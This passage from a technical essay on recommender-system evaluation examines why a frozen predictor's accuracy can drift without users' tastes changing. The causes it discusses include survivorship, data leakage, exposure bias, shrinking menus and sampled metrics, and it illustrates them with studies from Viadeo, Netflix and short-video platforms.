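A frozen model's inputs can still grow. A viewer who had watched ten titles by January may have watched 200 by December, and the model receives all of them as input. If her habits stay the same, a longer history may lower the conditional entropy of her next choice, on average, but cannot raise it. The model's score for her may therefore improve because it has more of her history to work from. The score may also get worse, because the model can use the extra titles badly and so increase the mismatch.

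Capping the length of the history is therefore part of freezing the predictor. Many models that process a history in order already have a cap, because the memory they need grows with the square of the length. But under a cap of 50 titles, a viewer who starts with ten can still gain 40. The analyst should either leave out viewers who are below the cap on the start date or cap each viewer's history at its length on that date.

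Long histories may not help in practice. In *Do Loyal Users Enjoy Better Recommendations?*, Ji, Sun and colleagues (2022) tested five recommenders on four datasets. They split the users in half by number of past interactions and, separately, by time since the first one. On MovieLens, the heavier half averaged 505 interactions and the lighter half 61. The three recommenders that give old and new choices equal weight generally made worse predictions for heavy and long-standing users. The two that take the order of choices into account did about equally well for long-standing and newer users, and on Amazon electronics they did better for heavy users. Ji, Sun and colleagues suspect that old choices make predictions worse once people's interests have changed. But they compared different people at one time, so their results don't show how the score for one person changes as her history grows.

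All five recommenders did better for users who had been active recently. On Yelp, the more recently active half averaged 12.5 days since their previous interaction, and the other half averaged 283 days. If people watch more in winter, the gaps between their choices shorten, and the score may rise even if their tastes have not changed. Capping each history at the last 50 titles does not prevent this, because a faster viewer's last 50 titles are more recent. The analyst can check for this effect by comparing months only among choices that follow gaps of similar length.

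Scoring more choices differs from using longer histories because it narrows the error bars on the frozen predictor's accuracy without changing the expected score. If the predictor is right 30 per cent of the time and the choices are independent, the standard error of its measured accuracy is √(0.3 × 0.7 / n), where n is the number of choices. This gives 1.4 percentage points for 1,000 choices and 0.14 for 100,000. A larger test set also makes very small changes statistically significant, including changes due to ageing or the season. Choices by the same viewer are not independent, so a million choices by 500 people provide much less information than the formula implies.

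### Who is still watching

Average accuracy can rise because the people who were hard to predict have left. Suppose the video service has 1,000 viewers who all make the same number of choices. The frozen predictor is right 50 per cent of the time about 500 steady viewers and 10 per cent of the time about 500 erratic ones, so its overall accuracy is 30 per cent. During the year 45 steady viewers and 255 erratic ones cancel. Accuracy among the 700 who remain is

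(455 × 0.5 + 245 × 0.1) / 700 = 36 per cent.

The score has risen by six points and nobody has changed.

*Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (Ma, 2024) gives a simple model of how this happens. Each user has a recommendation quality q, such as the rate at which she clicks on recommendations, and a robustness e that the service cannot observe. In every period she leaves with probability (1 − q)(1 − e). In the model, q and e are each either 0.25 or 0.75. If all four combinations are equally common among new users, average quality is 0.5 for new users but 0.625 for current users, because users with good recommendations stay longer.

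If new users keep arriving at a constant rate, Ma's system reaches a steady state with an average of 0.625. Turnover produces a trend only while the system is out of balance, such as after a change of algorithm, but this can last a long time. In one of Ma's simulations, average quality jumps when the new algorithm arrives, then falls over many periods to well below its original level.

The usual remedy is to follow a fixed cohort, the same set of people from start to finish. This keeps newcomers out, but it makes the problem worse if the analyst scores only the people who remain. With Ma's numbers, a cohort of joiners would start with an average quality of 0.5 and reach 0.54 after one period and 0.68 after twelve, even though each person's quality stayed constant.

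The analyst should compare the remaining people with their own earlier scores. In the video example, accuracy for the 700 who stayed was already 36 per cent in January, so it has not changed. To account for the 300 who cancelled, the analyst can weight the remaining viewers so that they also represent similar viewers who left. Since 91 per cent of the steady viewers stayed and 49 per cent of the erratic ones, each remaining steady viewer is weighted by 1/0.91 and each remaining erratic viewer by 1/0.49. This restores January's mix of steady and erratic viewers and gives an accuracy of 30 per cent.

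The weights are right only if the people who left would have gone on choosing like the similar people who stayed. They fail if viewers cancel because their tastes have just changed, or for an unrecorded reason that also affects how predictable they are. Without such an assumption, the analyst knows only that December accuracy for the original 1,000 would have been between 25 and 55 per cent, because the predictor might have been wrong about everything the missing 300 chose, or right about all of it. With so many people missing, the range is too wide for the analyst to detect a six-point change.

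Public datasets are poorly suited to this approach because most people do not stay in them for long. *A Critical Study on Data Leakage in Recommender System Offline Evaluation* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2021) examined four datasets that each cover ten years. In each, the average user was active for less than four years. Many MovieLens users entered all their ratings on a single day.

Accuracy should also be calculated for each viewer first and then averaged across viewers. Otherwise, if steady viewers start to watch twice as much while erratic ones watch the same amount, steady viewers make up a larger share of the choices, and accuracy per choice rises even though nobody has left.

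### Habits that form anyway

A fixed cohort also has a drawback, because everyone in it gets older and more used to the service. New subscribers try things out for a few weeks and then settle on a handful of series and a regular evening. If the frozen predictor was trained mostly on established viewers, it will predict newcomers more accurately as they become more like those viewers. Changes in people's lives have similar effects, as when a student takes a job and starts watching at fixed hours.

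People form habits of this kind without any recommender. *From Occasional to Steady* (2025) studied attendance at the largest gym chain in Türkiye. Its data did not measure habit directly, so it used persistence instead and modelled how the repetition of early visits relates to the risk of dropping out. Habit and turnover are hard to separate in data like these. Long-standing members may be more regular than new ones because they have formed a habit, or because the irregular members have already quit.

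The length of the observation period can also affect measured predictability. *Limits of Predictability in Top-N Recommendation* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier study of electronic purchases, which found that shoppers' visits to merchants are less predictable in the short run than in the long run. An analyst who compares a few weeks of data in January with a full year of data in December could mistake this difference for a change in the shoppers.

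To allow for tenure, the analyst can compare people from different calendar months who have subscribed for the same length of time, such as six months. If viewers in their sixth month in December are more predictable than those who were in their sixth month in June, longer tenure is not the explanation, though the two groups joined at different times and may be different sorts of people. The comparison also can't separate habits that form anyway from habits that the recommender encourages, because six months of subscribing also means six months of exposure to the recommender.

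### Later data in the training set

The test assumes that the frozen predictor was trained on no data from after its start date. Common ways of dividing data violate this. Researchers often hold out each user's last choice and train on everything else. This preserves the order of choices within each user's history but not across users, because they finish at different times. Suppose Anna stops watching in March, and Ben, who shares her tastes, carries on until December. A model trained on both uses what Ben watched in the autumn to predict Anna's last choice in March.

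Ji and colleagues showed that four standard recommenders, trained in this way, all suggested items that did not yet exist when the user made the choice being predicted. Adding more data from after that choice sometimes raised accuracy and sometimes lowered it. Only splitting the data at a single date for all users avoids this leakage, and a survey they cite found that about 12 per cent of 85 recommender papers from 2017 to 2019 used such a split.

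In a frozen-predictor test, leakage can bias the trend in either direction. If the January baseline comes from choices held out at random, while every later month falls after the training period, the baseline will probably be too high and the score will seem to fall. Liu measured the difference for advertising clicks. At one starting date, the AUC was about 0.014 higher with a random split than on the next day's traffic, though the random split had about 20 per cent more training data, which may explain some of the gap. When Liu moved the training period forward by a day, the difference was close to zero. The bias is therefore too unstable to correct with a standard adjustment.

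The accuracy trend tilts upward if information from later months gets into the predictor. This can happen through a table of popular titles computed over the whole year, or through a ready-made text model whose training data run past the start date. The analyst needs to check the dates of every component as well as those of the viewing logs.

The training data should still run right up to the start date, because a predictor that is already out of date on its first day has a large starting mismatch, which makes false alarms possible. *Time to Split* (2025) reports that a recommender's score on beauty products rose from 0.022 to 0.040 after retraining that included the most recent data, which the researchers had at first set aside for choosing between models. The gain came partly from having more data and partly from the data being newer.

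## When the data record what the system chose to show

A frozen predictor's accuracy can rise because the service has started to show different titles, even if the training data are clean, the histories are capped and the group of viewers is stable. Viewers mostly choose from what is on their screens, so the log reflects the deployed system's decisions as well as their own.

Suppose, as before, that the video service begins to show mostly thrillers, and that the frozen predictor is right 40 per cent of the time on screens made up mostly of thrillers and 20 per cent of the time on other screens. In January, 40 per cent of choices come from thriller screens, and the predictor's overall accuracy is 28 per cent. By December, 70 per cent of choices come from thriller screens and overall accuracy has risen to 34 per cent, although viewers respond to each kind of screen just as they did before.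 If the predictor had instead been right 20 per cent of the time on thriller screens and 40 per cent on others, its accuracy would have fallen from 32 to 26 per cent. If the service retrains its recommender on this log, the recommender will learn to predict that people like thrillers and will promote still more of them.

Researchers call this exposure bias. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) describes earlier work that separates two sources of it. One is overexposure, where the system shows some items more often than others. The other is competition, where an item gains or loses choices because of what appears next to it. Users will often choose a mediocre thriller when it appears among documentaries they don't want, even if the service shows it no more often than anything else.

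### Two fixed recommenders at Viadeo

The closest early case of accuracy drift in a fixed predictor comes from Viadeo, a professional social network. Its users could list skills on their profiles, such as project management, and Viadeo sometimes suggested skills to add. *Reducing Offline Evaluation Bias in Recommendation Systems* (de Myttenaere, Golden and colleagues, 2014) studied 34,448 users and tracked the scores of two recommenders from day 300 to day 500 after the feature's launch. Viadeo ran campaigns of personalised suggestions on days 330 and 430.

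Both recommenders were constant, meaning that each suggested the same five skills to everybody throughout. The first suggested the five skills that Viadeo itself recommended most between days 320 and 480. The second suggested the five most common skills on day 300 among those that Viadeo never recommended in that period. To score them, the researchers repeatedly picked a user at random, hid one of that user's skills at random, and checked whether it was among the recommender's five. For a constant recommender g, the score on day t is therefore

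Lₜ(g) = Σ Pₜ(i),

where the sum runs over its five skills and Pₜ(i) is the probability that the test draws skill i.

Neither recommender could learn anything, yet the score of the one that agreed with Viadeo's system rose by more than 25 per cent, and the score of the one that disagreed fell by 33 per cent.

The second score fell, which did not require users to delete anything. If a user lists four skills, including project management, the chance of drawing project management is 25 per cent. If she accepts a suggested fifth skill, the chance drops to 20 per cent. Her ability to manage projects has not changed, and she probably had the fifth skill before Viadeo suggested it. De Myttenaere and colleagues point out that people may accept a suggestion because they like new things, especially when accepting takes little effort.

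The researchers chose the agreeing recommender with hindsight, because nobody on day 300 could have known what Viadeo would promote up to day 480. A fixed predictor therefore gains 25 per cent if it happens to agree with the later campaigns, but a typical frozen predictor would agree less closely. However, the test drew from whole profiles, including skills that users had listed long before, so a frozen predictor scored only on each month's new choices could show a larger effect.

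### Correcting for item frequencies

De Myttenaere and colleagues rejected the simplest remedy, which is to keep testing on the day-300 data, because it ignores new users and real changes in profiles. They kept the new data and changed how often the test draws each skill. Skill i gets a weight ωᵢ, and the probability of drawing it from user u's profile becomes

Pₜ(i | u, ω) = ωᵢ Pₜ(i | u) / Σⱼ ωⱼ Pₜ(j | u).

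Averaging over users gives a weighted frequency Pₜ(i | ω) for each skill. The method then picks the weights that bring these frequencies as close as possible to those on the start date, by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence

D(ω) = Σ P₀(i) ln [P₀(i) / Pₜ(i | ω)].

In the example of the woman with five skills, a weight of one half on the suggested skill lowers its chance of being drawn from 20 to 11 per cent and raises that of project management to 22 per cent. To save computing time, the researchers adjusted only the skills whose frequencies had changed most. Twenty weights were enough to stabilize the score of the agreeing recommender, since Viadeo's campaigns had changed the frequencies of exactly the skills it suggested. The other recommender needed more weights because the frequencies of its own five skills had changed less, and its score had fallen because of small increases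 in the frequencies of many other skills.

Two later papers, *Reducing offline evaluation bias of collaborative filtering algorithms* (2015) and *Study of a bias in the offline evaluation of a recommendation algorithm* (2015), try the same correction on collaborative filtering, which bases suggestions on similarities between users. In data covering 18,294 users and 180 skills, the scores of two collaborative filtering algorithms dropped sharply after the first campaign. Reweighting reduced the drop but did not remove it.

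This is because the campaigns had also changed which users resembled one another. If Viadeo persuades many accountants and many designers to list the same spreadsheet program, an algorithm that compares profiles will treat the two groups as more alike. Drawing that skill less often in the test does not undo the similarity. These algorithms were not strictly frozen, because they compared users' current profiles. A frozen predictor would keep the similarities it had learned by the start date, but its inputs include the viewer's history, which a campaign also changes.

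A more basic drawback of the correction is that it can hide induced predictability, because it restores the old item frequencies whatever caused them to change. If a recommender gave people a taste for thrillers, reweighting thrillers to their January share would remove the effect the analyst wanted to find. So if a rise in accuracy disappears after the correction, viewers may still have changed, although a rise that remains can't be due to item frequencies alone.

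### Algorithmic confounding

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) shows with simulations that behaviour can become more uniform even if nobody's tastes change. A user's tastes affect both what the system recommends and what the user picks, so it is hard to separate the influence of tastes from that of recommendations in a log. Chaney and colleagues call this problem algorithmic confounding. Each simulated community had 100 users with fixed preferences. In every round, each user picked one item based on how much she expected to like it and how high the system had ranked it. The researchers compared six recommenders, including one that ranked items at random and an ideal one that knew each user's true preferences.

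To measure uniformity, they paired each user with the one the recommender rated most similar and divided the number of items both had chosen by the number either had chosen. They compared the result with the same measure under the ideal recommender. When they trained the recommenders only once, after 50 rounds, users' choices became slightly more similar than under the ideal recommender and then returned to its level. When they retrained in every round, all the recommenders that learned from behaviour made users' choices more alike than their tastes justified, and the excess kept growing. Users whose choices were most uniform generally also benefited least from them.

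Chaney and colleagues measured similarity rather than predictability, but people who choose the same things are easier to predict from one another. Their users also had to pick something in every round and could never pick the same thing twice, so the effect sizes do not carry over to a real service. Still, the comparison between the two training schedules suggests that a deployed system that keeps learning will change behaviour more than a frozen one, and so that a passive probe beside a learning system has more to detect.

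Chaney and colleagues also warned that held-out data collected under one recommender favour other recommenders that resemble it. For example, many researchers test new algorithms on data from MovieLens, a film-rating site that recommends films by collaborative filtering. Live experiments don't fully avoid this problem. Zheng and Zhao (2025), of the games company Roblox, argue in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* that a new model is tested on users whose data the existing model has already shaped, so its measured effect can differ a lot from its effect once it serves all users.

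### Four films out of 3,449

A few heavily promoted items can decide the result of a test. *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis, 2020) compares two recommenders on about 200,000 MovieLens ratings, using a score that rewards a model for ranking well-liked films near the top. The first model scored 0.373 and the second 0.369, a statistically significant difference. The four films with the highest estimated exposure accounted for 1 per cent of the ratings. On the other 99 per cent, the second model was significantly better, at 0.350 against 0.339. The first model scored higher overall because of its lead on the four films, where it scored 0.695 against 0.418.

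In the classic form of Simpson's paradox, one option does better in every subgroup but worse overall. Here each model did better in one subgroup, so the name doesn't quite fit, but the practical problem is the same.

Jadidinejad and colleagues could check which answer was right on two of their datasets, because some users had also rated items picked at random. One dataset came from Yahoo's music service, where 5,400 people each rated ten random songs. The first of two models scored higher on the ordinary ratings (0.270 to 0.266), but the second scored higher on the random songs (0.172 to 0.169). They then ranked 104 models on the ordinary test and again on the random one. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.62 for the Yahoo data and only 0.20 for a small dataset on coat shopping. When they scored heavily exposed items separately from the rest and combined the results in proportion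 to the number of ratings, the correlations rose to 0.71 and 0.28.

The same check is easy to run on a frozen predictor. The analyst can calculate its accuracy separately for the few most promoted titles and for all the others, and be suspicious if accuracy rises only for the most promoted. But Jadidinejad and colleagues had no record of what each service had shown, so they estimated exposure from the number of ratings an item received. Their method therefore can't distinguish a film that the system promoted from one that people sought out.

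### How much of viewing the recommendations cause

More recent studies have records of what users were shown, and they show how strongly users' apparent behaviour depends on it. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Category Means Move*, used KuaiRand, a public log from a short-video app that occasionally replaced a recommended video with a random one. They compared the same 12,472 users and the same 5,486 videos under both conditions. The average watch ratio, roughly the share of a video that a person watches, was 0.336 for videos the app's system chose and 0.133 for videos chosen at random. On average, about 73 per cent of the gap within a category remained when they compared each video with itself across the two conditions, so the gap did not come mainly from the system showing better videos. It probably arose because the system showed each video to people who would enjoy it, though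 a video's position in the list, which the log does not record, may also matter.

Netflix data allow a finer division. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, most of them Netflix employees, modelled the daily choices of about two million American subscribers over 35 days in early 2025. In their model, each title has a certain appeal to each viewer, based on what she has watched before, and gets a bonus if it appears among her recommendations. The size of the bonus depends on the title and its place on the screen. They then asked why a viewer to whom Netflix recommends a title is more likely to watch it than an average viewer to whom it does not, and split the difference into three parts:

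- Selection, the greater inclination that the first viewer would have had without the recommendation, accounts for 51.3 per cent.
- Exposure, the effect of recommending the title to an average viewer, accounts for 6.8 per cent.
- Targeting, the additional effect of recommending it to someone whom the system picked out, accounts for 41.9 per cent.

Exposure is a small part of the total, but recommending a title to an average viewer still roughly triples the chance that she watches it. Recommendations cause nearly half of the difference through exposure and targeting together. A service that improves its targeting during the year will therefore change what people watch, and perhaps a frozen predictor's score, without changing anyone's tastes.

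The same model also predicts that if Netflix returned to matrix factorisation, the kind of algorithm it used ten years earlier, viewing would fall by 4 per cent and a standard index of how concentrated viewing is on a few titles would rise by 37.5 per cent. Recommending the most popular titles to everyone would raise the index by 42.5 per cent. The simulated viewers' tastes stay the same, but their viewing becomes concentrated on fewer titles, which usually makes choices easier to predict.

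These figures depend on the assumption that, once the model accounts for what the recommender knew about a viewer, the remaining differences in what the recommender showed her were effectively random. Zielnicki and colleagues tested the model against an experiment that made some kinds of title more prominent and others less so. Its predictions of which titles people would switch to correlated at 0.86 with what happened. But the model gives a recommended title the same bonus for every viewer, so in the model targeted viewers respond more strongly only because they were already more inclined to watch it. The 41.9 per cent therefore does not show whether some people are more suggestible than others, or whether anyone became more suggestible over time.

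### A campaign that the recommender learned from

Even a short campaign can affect the log for weeks. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied an experiment on a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users. For about a week in spring 2022, the platform slightly boosted the ranking of videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to bed. The boost applied between 1 and 5 a.m. to a random 10 per cent of users, and it ended for each user once one of the videos had appeared in their feed. In a sample of 200,000 users, 18.5 per cent of the treatment group received such a video, compared with 2.3 per cent of the control group.

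During the campaign, people in the treatment group used the app 2.18 per cent more than the control group overall and 14.75 per cent more late at night. Eight weeks later, their late-night use was still 3.6 per cent higher.

To find out why, Luo and colleagues divided the videos that people played in each category into two factors:

played = recommended × conversion rate,

where the conversion rate is the share of recommended videos that a person goes on to play. The first factor describes what the system offered and the second how people responded. What the system offered had changed, and the change lasted. Games made up 3.9 per cent of the control group's feed, and the treatment group's share was about 4 per cent higher than that in relative terms, both during the campaign and in the eight weeks after it. In general, categories gained more if celebrity fans had already been seeing a lot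 of them. The researchers conclude that people's reactions to the celebrity videos taught the recommender something about them, and that it went on acting on this after the boost had ended.

Conversion rates also rose in almost every category, but the cause is less clear. The increases did not depend on how closely a category was linked to celebrity content, so Luo and colleagues think the recommender had become better at picking videos within each category. They can't rule out that people had come to like the app more, though viewing of live streams, which the feed's ranking did not affect, stayed the same. They also couldn't observe what the recommender had learned, so they inferred it from the feeds.

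When measuring a frozen predictor's accuracy, leaving out the weeks of a campaign is not enough, because the recommender may carry the campaign's effects into later weeks that appear normal.

### Whether the user has changed

Suppose a viewer rarely watched thrillers in January but watches them most evenings in December, after the service has put them at the top of her screen for months. She may always have been willing to watch a thriller if one was easy to find, in which case only what she is offered has changed. She may have learned from the recommendations that certain thrillers exist or are good, which would change her knowledge but not her taste. Or she may have come to like thrillers, or got used to watching whatever is listed first. Her log could look the same in all of these cases.

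The answer depends partly on what the frozen predictor takes as input. If its inputs include the titles on a user's screen, a new kind of screen counts as a new situation, and the method of Cai and colleagues can separate the effect of changed situations from that of changed choices. If the inputs leave out the screen, a screen of documentaries in January and a screen of thrillers in December can count as the same situation, and the method will attribute the difference to a change in how people choose. Chaney and colleagues advise services to log what the system recommended along with what people did. Without that record, an analyst can't separate the two effects.

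Luo and colleagues' two factors similarly separate the offer from the response. But their conversion rate for "games" can rise because the system now picks better games for people, so the response factor can still reflect a change in the offer. The offer has to be described in enough detail to exclude this, but the more detailed the description, the fewer screens from January and December will match.

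When a viewer keeps watching thrillers after the service stops promoting them, this is evidence that she has changed only if her screen has returned to what it was before the promotion. In the sleep-reminder experiment, late-night use stayed high for weeks after the boost ended, at least partly because the recommender had not gone back to its old behaviour. The cleanest comparison would show similar viewers the same screens in January and in December, so that a rise in accuracy could not come from a change in the titles on offer.

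A service can make people's choices more predictable just by controlling what they see, including how many options they have. This falls short of Russell's claim, which is about preferences, and the effect should disappear once the service restores the earlier screens. In a weaker case, choices are no more predictable than before, and the service has only shifted its offer towards titles that the frozen predictor happened to rate highly. The Viadeo scores alone can't distinguish these cases. A companion model helps, because its loss will not fall if the only change is better agreement with the frozen predictor.

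### Remedies and what they cost

Reweighting by item frequency needs no experiment, but it can erase real changes along with false ones. The alternatives need either better records or some control over what people see.

One is to record the probability with which the system showed each item. The analyst can then weight the choices so that every month's score refers to the same rule for showing things. If pₜ(a | x) is the probability that the system showed title a in situation x during month t, and q(a | x) is the probability under a fixed reference rule, each observation gets the weight

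q(a | x) / pₜ(a | x).

Suppose the reference rule gives each of 20 titles a 5 per cent chance of filling one slot on the screen. If in December the service had a 50 per cent chance of showing a thriller there and a 1 per cent chance of showing a documentary, the thriller's weight is 0.1 and the documentary's is 5. A viewer's response to the documentary then counts 50 times as much as a response to the thriller. A few responses to rarely shown titles can therefore dominate the score and make it erratic. Weighting also cannot correct for titles that the service never showed.

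Most recommenders also do not choose items at random, so they have no such probabilities to record. Estimating them afterwards is a poor substitute. When Jadidinejad and colleagues weighted individual ratings by estimated probabilities, their results did not match the random test significantly better.

Netflix gets around this by choosing each title's artwork and preview clips at random, with known probabilities, for a small fraction of its traffic, as Kong, Abbasi and colleagues describe in *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (2026). They say that tests on ordinary logs systematically underrate any model whose choices differ from those of the system that produced the logs, and that exact probabilities have been the most important factor in making tests on past data agree with live results. Random selection also means that some users see less suitable choices.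 *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) studies this trade-off between accurate estimates and a good experience for users while the data are collected.

The simplest version is to show a small number of items chosen uniformly at random. Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that fully random recommendations would cut viewing on Netflix by 16 per cent. Giving them to one viewer in a hundred would therefore cut total viewing by roughly 0.16 per cent, though the loss would fall entirely on those viewers. KuaiRand spreads the loss more thinly by occasionally replacing one video in a list with a random draw from a pool of 7,583. Another compromise, in *ACT* (2025), is to show two randomly chosen items in prominent positions on a small fraction of requests, because shuffling whole lists can noticeably spoil the experience.

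Besides removing bias, a random slot helps the frozen-predictor test by keeping the rule for choosing its item constant while people remain exposed to the deployed system everywhere else. If the service draws from the same pool all year, and the frozen predictor gets better at predicting which random videos people will play, the deployed system's choice of videos cannot directly explain the improvement. Several other explanations remain. The system still chooses the surrounding items, so the random video's competition can change. Viewers' histories still grow, and the pool gets older. People also play few random videos, and if they start playing even fewer, log loss can fall for that reason alone, as it did with Liu's advertising clicks.

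A random sample can also help correct the main log. Zhang, Lu and colleagues measured the gap between ordinary and random watch ratios in each category over nine days, then used those gaps as fixed corrections for the following eight days. The average error was 0.025, compared with 0.053 for a single correction across all categories. They do not claim that the corrections would work elsewhere, and over a year the gaps would probably change as the recommender changed.

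The remaining option is to score only unprompted choices, such as titles that people find by typing a name into the search box. This does not make the service worse for viewers, but the log has to record how each person reached each item. Jadidinejad and colleagues knew of no public dataset with enough detail for this. Some companies do have such data. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) draws on six months of linked records from a news app and separates the preferences people stated, the articles the app recommended, the part of the app they came through, and the articles they opened. As the title suggests, though, a record that an article was shown does not prove that anyone looked at it.

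Searches also depend partly on the recommender. A viewer may search for a film because the service recommended it the night before. The search page can be personalised too. Kong and colleagues report that Netflix tested artwork matched to the search query, which slightly raised the rate at which people played what they found. People also search most when their recommendations don't include something they want to watch. If the recommender improves over the year, the remaining searches will come from different people in different moods, and the frozen predictor's accuracy on them may change for that reason.

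## How fewer options raise accuracy without changing tastes

A viewer's choices become easier to predict when the service gives her fewer options, even if she likes every title as much as before. Suppose her favourite title has a fixed weight of 3 and every other title has a fixed weight of 1. She picks each title on her screen with a probability equal to its weight divided by the total weight on the screen. *Learning Multinomial Logits in O(n log n) time* (2026) describes this model, the multinomial logit, as a common way to model how choices depend on the options available. With ten titles, including her favourite, the total weight is 12, so she picks her favourite 3 times in 12. With three titles, including her favourite, the total is 5, so she picks it 3 times in 5.

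| | Ten titles | Three titles |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that she picks her favourite | 25% | 60% |
| Entropy of her choice, in nats (units of natural logarithm) | 2.21 | 0.95 |
| Entropy divided by the logarithm of the number of titles | 0.960 | 0.865 |
| Chance of the favourite, when she picks either it or one particular rival | 75% | 75% |

Dividing by the logarithm of the number of titles, which is the entropy of a purely random pick, removes the effect of menu length only for people who pick at random. A title with a weight of 3 makes up a smaller share of the total weight on a longer menu, so the viewer's choices are closer to random, and with 100 titles the ratio reaches 0.997. An analyst who used this ratio to compare months with different menu lengths would still see a trend.

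Splitting the loss into entropy and mismatch doesn't expose the problem either, because the entropy has fallen. If the frozen predictor takes the screen as an input and has learned the right weights, its loss drops from 2.21 to 0.95 and its mismatch is zero throughout. Without the screen as an input, it still spreads its probability over all ten titles. Its loss then drops only to 1.83, which is 0.88 above the entropy because of the probability it assigns to the seven missing titles. Its accuracy rises from 25 to 60 per cent in both cases, since the favourite is always its best guess. A companion model would also show that choices had become less uncertain.

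Accuracy can rise even if the service removes the favourite. If the screen shows three equally attractive titles, a predictor that is given those titles will be right a third of the time whichever one it picks, which is better than 25 per cent. A predictor that isn't given them will keep predicting the missing favourite and always be wrong.

### When the comparison with one rival fails

The 75 per cent in the table stays constant because of the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the assumption that the relative odds of choosing between two items do not depend on what else is on offer. If IIA holds, an analyst can compare months without adjusting for menu length by using only the occasions when the screen showed both the favourite and the rival and the viewer picked one of them. This requires a record of the alternatives on each screen, which *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That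 Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* identifies as the main difference between choice models and ordinary collaborative filtering on clicks.

IIA fails when options are near-copies of each other. Bierlaire's *Nested logit models* gives the standard example of a commuter who chooses equally often between a car and a bus that take the same time. If half the buses are red and half are blue, a model that assumes IIA and treats them as separate options predicts that the car's share will drop to a third, even though the colour of a bus doesn't affect whether people drive. Likewise, if a service drops one of two very similar cycling documentaries, that film's viewers will mostly move to the other one, and the odds between the remaining documentary and a drama will change.

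IIA can also fail because people compare the options with one another. *Categorize and randomize* (2024) describes two well-known cases. Adding a car that is worse than car A in every respect makes people more likely to choose A, which is the attraction effect. Adding an extreme option can make a middling one look like a compromise. Corrêa, Sankagiri and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models*, looked for such effects in surveys that asked which of several foods was most similar to a target food. They designed one set of questions to provoke violations and assembled the other at random from the same hundred foods. Answers to both sets violated IIA to a comparable degree. Judging similarity isn't the same as choosing what to watch, but the result suggests that violations can occur without specially constructed menus.

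Corrêa and colleagues also checked that their respondents behaved as a single population, because a mixture of groups can violate IIA even if every group obeys it. Suppose half of all viewers choose the documentary over the drama three times in four and never watch thrillers. The other half choose the drama over the documentary three times in four, but pick a thriller 80 per cent of the time when one is available. With a thriller on the menu, the documentary gets 40 per cent of all choices and the drama 20, so the documentary gets two thirds of the choices that go to either. Without the thriller, it gets half. The pooled figure changes by 17 points although no one's tastes have changed, so the analyst should make the comparison within each viewer before averaging.

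### How many titles the predictor has to rank

The analyst can produce a similar effect by shortening the list of candidates in the test, even if the menus stay the same. Many tests ask a model to rank the item a user chose against a list of other candidates, and count a hit if it comes in the top five or ten. In *RPSD* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a recommender called CL4SRec put the right film in its top five 76 per cent of the time with 10 candidates and 14 per cent of the time with 100. Random guessing would score 50 and 5 per cent. The model did 1.5 times as well as chance on the short list and 2.9 times as well on the long one, so dividing by chance does not make the two scores comparable.

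Researchers used to shorten the list mainly to save computing time. They ranked the chosen item against perhaps 100 random ones, sometimes from a catalogue of two million. *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation*, first published by Krichene and Rendle in 2020, reports this practice and shows that it can reverse the order of two models. In a catalogue of 10,000 items, a recommender that always ranks the right item 100th never gets a hit in the top ten. But only about 1 per cent of the other items rank above the right one, so a random sample of 99 will contain about one of them, and the recommender scores a hit practically every time. A rival that ranks the right item second a fifth of the time, and far down otherwise, has a higher true hit rate, 20 per cent, but a lower sampled one, about 57 per cent.

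The reason is that if the true rank is r among n items, each random item outranks the right one with probability (r − 1)/(n − 1). With m random items, the expected rank in the sample is

1 + m(r − 1)/(n − 1),

which is much closer to the top than r. Krichene and Rendle advised against sampling, and offered corrections for those who have to do it, the simplest of which scales the sampled rank back up before scoring. The AUC was the only measure they examined that sampling does not bias.

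In a frozen-predictor test, ranking the right title against only a sample of candidates can also hide a trend. If an ageing predictor goes from ranking the right title 5th to ranking it 100th, its true top-ten hit rate falls from 100 per cent to zero, but its sampled hit rate hardly moves. Corrections can't fully recover the difference. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation*, call this a blind spot. With 100 items sampled from 10,000, coming first in the sample shows only that an item is probably around the top 100. They propose doubling the sample for any user whose item comes first, until it no longer does or the sample reaches a set maximum size.

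Later work questioned whether the full catalogue is the right standard. A test on the full catalogue treats every title a person hasn't chosen as one she doesn't want, though she may never have heard of it. Ihemelandu and Ekstrand (2023), in *Candidate Set Sampling for Evaluating Top-N Recommendation*, simulated users whose preferences they knew completely. Testing on the full catalogue made every recommender look much worse than it was, and sampled lists gave scores closer to the true ones. But uniform sampling has its own bias. The items people choose tend to be more popular than randomly drawn ones, so a model can score well just by favouring popular items. If viewing became more concentrated on hits during the year, this bias would probably raise a frozen predictor's score. Drawing the random items in proportion to their popularity reduces the problem.

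Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026) checked these options in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, using data from people who had given feedback on far more items than usual. They ranked about a hundred model configurations on ordinary data and again on this fuller data, then measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. On film ratings from MovieLens, agreement was highest with popularity-weighted samples for top-ten lists (0.29) and with the full catalogue for top-100 lists (0.43). On KuaiRec, a dataset from a Chinese short-video app, tau was negative for every design, ranging from −0.17 to −0.59. They concluded that no design is best in every case.

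These studies compare many models at one time, whereas a frozen-predictor test follows one model over many months, so keeping the same rule for choosing candidates matters more than finding the ideal rule. But keeping the rule constant can conflict with keeping the number of candidates constant. *A Task-Centric Perspective on Recommendation Systems* (2025) argues that the candidates should be the items that were available when the user chose, which means the length of the list changes with the catalogue. An analyst can score the predictor on both the current catalogue and a list of constant length, and distrust a rise in accuracy that appears only on the current catalogue.

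### Whether feedback loops narrow what people consume

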